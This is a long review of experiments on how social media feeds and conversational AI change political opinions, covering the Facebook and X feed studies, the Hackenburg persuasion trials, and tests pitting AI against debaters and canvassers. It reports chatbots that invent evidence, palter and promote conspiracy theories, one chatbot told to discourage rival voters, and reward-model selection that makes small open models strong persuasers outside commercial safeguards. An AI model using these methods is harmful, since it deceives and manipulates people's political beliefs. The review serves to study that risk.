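Facebook deactivation may have reduced support for Donald Trump. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3 per cent of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden, but it missed the preregistered threshold for significance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. If the effect is real, it is large for a general election, where late campaign contact sways about one voter in 800. But this compares a single leaflet or visit with everything people saw on Facebook over five weeks.

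An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the effect may be different in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics from other sources. The choice of issues in each survey could also explain the difference.

The clearest political effect in 2020 was on participation, which fell by 0.17 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.09 among those who left Instagram. Most of this drop came from people posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online, which is partly to be expected when they leave a platform where they do these things. Turnout didn't change significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

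Campaigns also pay to put messages into feeds. A Cato Institute research brief on another study by Allcott and co-authors estimates that $1,000 of extra advertising on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 gained at most 30 net votes, of which at most 8.7 came from people who would otherwise not have voted. The brief concludes that the advertisements had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes but may still have been worth their low price.

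### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed. These "break glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of viral posts and increase moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. The public doesn't know when most of them began or exactly what they did.

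A critical article in *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group of the chronological-feed study. Suppose that, per thousand posts, the usual ranked feed would have contained ten untrustworthy ones, the ranked feed under the emergency measures five, and the chronological feed seven. The experiment would then show that ranking reduces misinformation, although in normal times it would increase it. Meta had cited the studies in its defence, so a misreading could have influenced policy. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the article with an editorial and an online reply from the original authors.

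The criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from untrustworthy content. It is weaker against the null results on attitudes, because the chronological feed changed what people saw without detectably changing what they thought. But those results apply to Facebook during an emergency, and the usual ranking might have had a different effect. The deactivation study is probably less vulnerable, because the criticism is about measures taken after the election, and Meta restored the accounts the day after the vote.

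The dispute also showed that the researchers depended on Meta. The company could not block publication, but it controlled the platform and the measuring tools. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

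### Reordering and switching feeds on X

Researchers ran two later experiments without the platform's help. In one, Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classified the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used their normal feeds for three days and then altered feeds for seven.

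Moving hostile posts down the feed made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0–100 scale, and adding such posts made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. According to Northeastern University, the changes in the version published in *Science* (2025) were about 2 points in each direction. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

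One change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent, yet they moved feelings by similar amounts. Adding hostility may therefore have a stronger effect than removing it, which Nyhan and colleagues had raised as a possible reason for their own null result. The evidence for this is thin because the confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling.

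In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, the default, and the rest the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on for some people and off for others. The table shows both effects in percentage points, each compared with people who kept their original setting.

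| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This is slightly more than the effect of deep canvassing, although the questions differed and the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

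The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. That pattern would fit Mercier's argument that people are most easily persuaded of things they already lean towards.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of the ranking outlasts its use because people follow accounts they discover through it, and still see those accounts after turning it off. They found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The same process could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they turned off Facebook's ranking for people who had used it for years.

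Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much control they like to have. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference between the two effects, but the researchers had no measure of personality. The results suggest that turning the ranking off would not reverse its effects, but the study didn't test this directly, because no one in it switched the ranking on for seven weeks and then off again.

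### Time, knowledge and mood

Ranking has a clearer effect on how much time people spend on a platform. Fortune reports that the chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, and that some of them moved to TikTok and YouTube. In the deactivation study, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left it spent roughly a quarter of that time on Instagram, news apps and, mostly, other social media. After the payments ended, they still spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook than the control group. But less hostile feeds need not drive users away, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

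Leaving Facebook made people less informed about the news. Their scores on recognising real events fell by 0.10 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, they were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They also seemed slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, and fewer of them believed that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots, but that improvement was not significant after correction. Overall political knowledge didn't change significantly.

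Effects on mood seem to be brief. When Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their emotions as they scrolled, those with fewer hostile posts in their feeds reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 0–100 scale. Adding hostile posts increased both emotions by similar amounts. Neither change was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found no effect on life satisfaction after seven weeks.

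### Years of use and whole societies

Changing someone's feed for a few weeks can't undo the effects of years of earlier use. If Facebook had already shaped a person's opinions, friendships and choice of news, taking it away in September might change little by November. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that results varied with how long people had been on Facebook, but they still call for longer experiments and studies of new users.

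Experiments that change individual feeds also miss any influence that reaches everyone. Suppose a rumour spreads on Facebook, television reports it, and people discuss it at work. People who have left Facebook hear it too, so comparing them with the control group leaves out most of the rumour's effect. Allcott and colleagues similarly note that shutting down a platform altogether could change what news outlets cover. The radio and Fox News studies capture more of these indirect effects because they compare whole towns or districts.

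Averages can also hide effects on heavy or unusual users. About a fifth of Facebook's American users, nearly 48 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues found no larger effects among these users, but people who take part in experiments may not be typical. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and fewer than 20,000 were in the main sample. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users on traits such as race, party and education, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to give up Facebook for $150.

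The platforms have also changed since these studies. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, which the University of Technology Sydney says could increase exposure to falsehoods there.

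## Experiments in which AI argues with people about politics and beliefs

Unlike a social media feed, which mostly reorders what other people have written, a conversational AI system writes its own arguments and can answer a person's objections one by one. Since 2024, several teams have randomly assigned people to discuss politics or conspiracy theories with these systems, and the effects are often larger than those of political advertisements in similar surveys.

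### An experiment on 707 issues

The largest of these experiments is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Its three studies involved 42,357 people, all UK adults who answer surveys for pay. Some took part more than once, so the total across the studies is 76,977 participants.

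Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, and explained their view in writing. They then had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports effects in "percentage points", which are points on the agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

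On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points, more than reading a message did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a smaller study. In the larger study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

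### Model size and post-training

A language model first learns from a huge body of text. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to behave as intended. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same conversational training to a range of open models, the largest with about 800 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the first stage of training added 1.8 points of persuasion. Across all the models, the increase was 1.6 points.

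Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own undisclosed ways. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although both of those are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. The two versions are probably the same size, so post-training is the likely reason. The trend across models predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

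The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. In one method, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which had no significant effect on persuasion. The other method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect 56,283 earlier conversations and record how far each participant's opinion moved.
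2. They train a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to any given point.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies to the participant's latest message.
4. The reward model predicts how far each draft would move this participant, given everything in the conversation so far.
5. The system sends the draft with the highest prediction, waits for an answer and returns to step 3.

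The system predicts the effect of each draft reply, given the conversation so far, and sends the one with the largest predicted effect. The persuading model does not change, so all the gain comes from selection, just as an engagement-ranked feed selects among existing posts.

The gain from choosing among drafts depends on how much they differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a perfect reward model choosing the best of 12 would gain about 1.6 points over a draft picked at random. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, it would gain about 0.4. This may be why the reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them helps less.

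With the reward model, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups without much computing power could therefore build a strong persuader and avoid any safeguards a commercial developer imposes.

### Elections in three countries and a ballot measure

Besides the American experiment, Lin and colleagues ran similar ones before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival. The Canadian and Polish effects are for chatbots with the standard instructions, and the Polish votes are for the first round.

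| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (points, 0–100 scale) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

A single chatbot's effect is smaller than these two-way gaps. In Canada, for example, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot.

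David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the shift among likely Trump voters was four times the effect of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020. That comparison sets a whole conversation against a short video, and it uses the group that shifted most.

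The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland because voters there knew the candidates less well. Most Americans had firm views of Donald Trump, whereas Carney had been prime minister for only weeks and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office. This would fit the campaign experiments, in which people were easier to persuade about less familiar choices. But the conversations also differed, as the Canadian and Polish chatbots discussed the policy issue each participant considered most important, while some of the American ones discussed the candidates' personalities.

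Some of the largest effects were on support for the ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group. With only 99 strong opponents in the sample, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people without extreme views, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against it. Views on legalising drugs in general moved in the same directions but by less, and views on cannabis did not change significantly.

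The chatbots were less reliable at motivating people to vote. In Canada, neither chatbot significantly raised the average stated likelihood of voting among its candidate's supporters. In Poland, the chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski raised it by 4.4 points out of 100, while the one for Nawrocki had no significant effect. Many participants had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase. 404 Media reports that the American chatbot also had instructions to discourage the rival's supporters from voting, and this had no significant effect.

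About a third of the initial shift in opinion remained when the team contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a similar share remained after a month.

### Why facts matter so much

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points. Models instructed to present facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

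This is almost the reverse of what Kalla and Broockman found in their immigration experiment, where canvassers who made arguments without exchanging stories had no detectable effect. One explanation is that an AI has no life of its own to tell stories about, and people may find it less empathic. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their result applies only to AI's use of these techniques. Another difference is that the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice against a group, while the models argued about a wide range of policies.

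To see why the factual approach worked, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it had to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise.

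This doesn't quite prove that the claims persuaded people, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. Instructions to use facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by telling some of their chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The gap in candidate preference dropped from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. A chatbot that avoids facts may also sound evasive, but together the two sets of results are strong evidence that factual claims cause much of the effect.

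These findings support one part of Hugo Mercier's theory, that people respond to reasons. But the theory also requires listeners to check what they hear, which nobody can do for 25 claims in nine minutes.

### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent of the claims did.

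The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o had to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The share was also about 13 percentage points lower for this version than for the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

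The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. That test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

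The team also estimated how persuasive an AI would be if it combined the best model, instructions, training and personal data. They used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims across all conversations, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate.

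*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), points out that chatbots were less accurate when supporting right-wing positions. According to the passage that Nature Asia quotes, this was true even when the models were told to be truthful. A right-wing campaign that used such a chatbot could therefore spread more false claims than its opponents without intending to deceive anyone.

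### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Much of this research builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. The method suits conspiracy theories because believers often have specific evidence in mind, which a chatbot can address directly but a leaflet may not cover. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to theories about events that are still developing.

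Conversations with AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every condition except the truthful one. The table shows how belief changed on a 0–100 scale.

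| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False share of claims made for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was free to lie, it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. Arguing against a theory did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. But participants in that experiment rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative, perhaps because it supported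 something they already half believed.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its effect when promoting the theories by about two-thirds, and had little impact on its effect when debunking them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the truthful version did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it once it began presenting accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect, partly because it paltered. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, so a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find no errors. For instance, a chatbot could say truthfully that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and leave the listener to conclude that the government is doing so again.

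This seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which false claims added nothing to persuasion, but the difference in topics may explain it. Policy disputes usually have real evidence on both sides, so a persuader does not need to invent any, whereas a false conspiracy theory has less real evidence to support it. Even so, more lying did not mean more persuasion, since Claude raised belief further than Gemini with less than half the share of false claims.

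The three newer models in the table mostly had larger effects than GPT-4o. This may be partly because they wrote more, about 2,580 words per conversation compared with about 1,250 for standard GPT-4o. But the researchers recruited the newer models' participants separately, and they were about ten years younger on average than those who talked to GPT-4o, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference.

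A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, received the same instructions but tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three developers' safeguards did not have the same effect.

Talking to the newer models also affected what people were willing to say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion willing to promote it rose by less than 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant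 for either model. People who have just come to suspect a conspiracy may keep the suspicion to themselves, which would slow the theory's spread.

### Does it help an AI to know its audience?

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In later studies they added nine details about the participant, including age, education, party and trust in AI. Giving models this information raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points overall, from a base of 8.5, and no method of doing so raised it by more than 1 point in any study.

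*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that GPT-4's tailored messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its generic ones. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation from their chatbot made no significant difference to its persuasiveness, although their estimate was much less precise.

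A well-known study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), seems to conflict with this. Its 900 participants held short, timed debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had basic information about the participant, such as their age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than participants whose human opponent lacked it. If the odds had been even, that would raise the probability from 50 to about 64 per cent. Without the information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

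The 81 per cent compares an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, so it combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage the AI would have had anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI, so only the data differed. The fact that one result was significant and the other was not doesn't show that personalisation works, because the two estimates may not differ significantly from each other. Salvi's sample was spread over four kinds of debate, and the interval around the 81 per cent runs from 26 to 161. The format may also have mattered, because someone who has to prepare an opening statement can use background information straight away, whereas in an open conversation people soon reveal what they think.

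Personal data should help an AI choose what to say only if different people respond to different arguments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed it substantially at first and then moved part of the way back. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction and frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while political identity made no reliable difference. These findings show that some people are easier to persuade than others, which could help a campaign decide whom to approach but not what to say.

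These studies measured personalisation as the effect of giving the AI a short profile of the participant, and that effect was small. Even without a profile, the AI could adapt to what participants wrote. The profiles were also unlike the months of private conversation that an AI companion might be able to draw on.

### Would the effects hold outside a survey?

Participants were paid, but money alone does not explain why they kept talking. In the British studies they averaged seven turns, though they could have stopped after two for the same fee. But they had volunteered for a survey and passed a writing test, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it is unclear how many people would choose to hold long, demanding political discussions with an AI. Few of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisements on Meta started such a discussion, even for a dollar.

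Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That could inflate the overall effects, but it does not easily explain why some effects were larger than others. Participants eager to please would have had as much reason to report being persuaded by a chatbot that avoided facts as by one that used them, yet the effect in Canada and Poland fell by more than half without facts. Some of the effect also lasted a month, which is weaker evidence against this explanation because people may try to be consistent with their earlier answers.

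Costello and colleagues also argue that a wish to please the researchers would have affected participants' willingness to share posts as much as their private beliefs, but when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, only their beliefs changed. This reply is less convincing, because someone might move a slider to please a researcher and still hesitate to write a post they would be embarrassed to share.

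The third objection, that participants heard only one side, is harder to answer. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, participants learned that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. New beliefs were therefore easy to reverse when the correction came within minutes and had the researchers' authority behind it, though political opponents rarely have either advantage.

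Discrediting an AI in advance may make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct the views of 2,144 Americans on economics. It was less persuasive with participants who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

The American election experiment gives some idea of what happens when people hear from both sides afterwards, because its participants spoke to the chatbot about two months before the vote and then went back to an intense presidential campaign. If a third of the 2.9-point gap remained when the researchers contacted them again, the two groups were then about one point apart on a 100-point scale.

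## Experiments on AI against expert persuaders and on real actions

Most of the experiments described so far compared an AI with an advertisement, a written message or an unrelated conversation. They don't show whether a skilled person would have been as persuasive in the same ten minutes, or whether people who change their answer on a slider will also act on it.

### Early comparisons with human persuaders

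The first tests mostly compared written messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's messages on divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and humans. It links most of the wide variation in results to the model, the topic and whether the AI could hold a conversation. But according to Karthik Tadepalli's essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the meta-analysis pooled only seven studies. That is too few to reliably separate the effects of these factors.

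The humans in such comparisons often had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid human persuaders when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for correct ones. In a live chat, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards an answer the researchers had picked, which was wrong about half the time.

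When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the correct answer and 10.3 when it argued for a wrong one. It got people to accept a wrong answer less than half the time. Its influence declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

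*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Advertisements are a weak comparison, though, because they can't respond to what a participant says.

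### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test of AI persuasion. Its four preregistered experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg also led the British study of 707 issues.

The first three experiments followed much the same procedure as that study, with participants rating a British policy position before and after a text conversation. Participants were randomly matched with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to use many facts, the approach that had worked best in the earlier study.

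The human persuaders competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The debaters each held about five practice conversations. The table shows how much more persuasive the AI was than each group.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points, 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
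| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Recruits from a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points. The human experts were still effective. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points compared with the control group, about half the AI's effect.

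Hackenburg and colleagues also found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI. Within each group, people's underlying persuasiveness seemed to vary little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average would therefore be only about 1.4 points more persuasive than the average debater. The estimates for individuals are less certain than those for groups, because the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each.

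The human persuaders would probably not have done better with a different style. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested whether training could make debaters as persuasive as the AI. Forty-three debaters, who had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The earlier gap was 6.0 points, but the two figures come from different experiments, so coaching may not explain the difference.

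The researchers also tested a constrained version of the AI, which had to match the debaters' average delay and message length. The AI's normal messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas uncoached debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54 words. Over six messages, that is about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debater.

Models don't reliably follow instructions about length, so the researchers calculated a new target for each model every day:

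next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 61 by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. Averaging 41 words in the second half would bring the model's overall average to 51.

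Slowing and shortening the AI's messages made it 4.2 points less persuasive, which brought it level with the coached debaters. It might still have beaten uncoached debaters, who had trailed it by more. The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Many claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when constrained. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned from it were each nearly 12 points out of 100 lower when it was constrained. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

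Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. These results count against the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that language models persuade by expressing more conviction. The evidence for claim density is stronger but still indirect, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. They also can't tell why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include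 the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones, and about as closely associated with persuasion. This gives more reason to doubt that listeners check what they hear, as Mercier's theory requires. The AI models differed widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so protection against inaccurate claims may depend more on developers than on listeners.

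### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence gap between them is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Some of the gap arose because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Donors in the AI group also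 gave about 13 pence more on average.

Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) cites several similar findings, in which people sometimes rated relationship advice from language models as more empathetic than advice from humans. But participants who rated the AI against the canvassers also rated it higher on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, including ones it had no instructions to use, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

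The comparison favours the AI because canvassers usually speak to people, and a typed chat removes their voice and physical presence. Participants were also giving away money they had just received.

### Signing petitions

The AI's donation strategy came from two earlier experiments, in which five of the same researchers tested whether AI could get people to take political action. The experiments involved 14,779 people, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked with an AI about one of several causes, such as protecting trees or letting asylum seekers work, or, in the control group, about an unrelated subject, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign a real petition by submitting their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

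The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- arousing empathy and moral outrage
- planning when, where and how to act
- encouraging people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values
- building up from small commitments to larger ones
- imagining the regret of doing nothing
- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action would achieve
- letting the AI choose freely among the other seven

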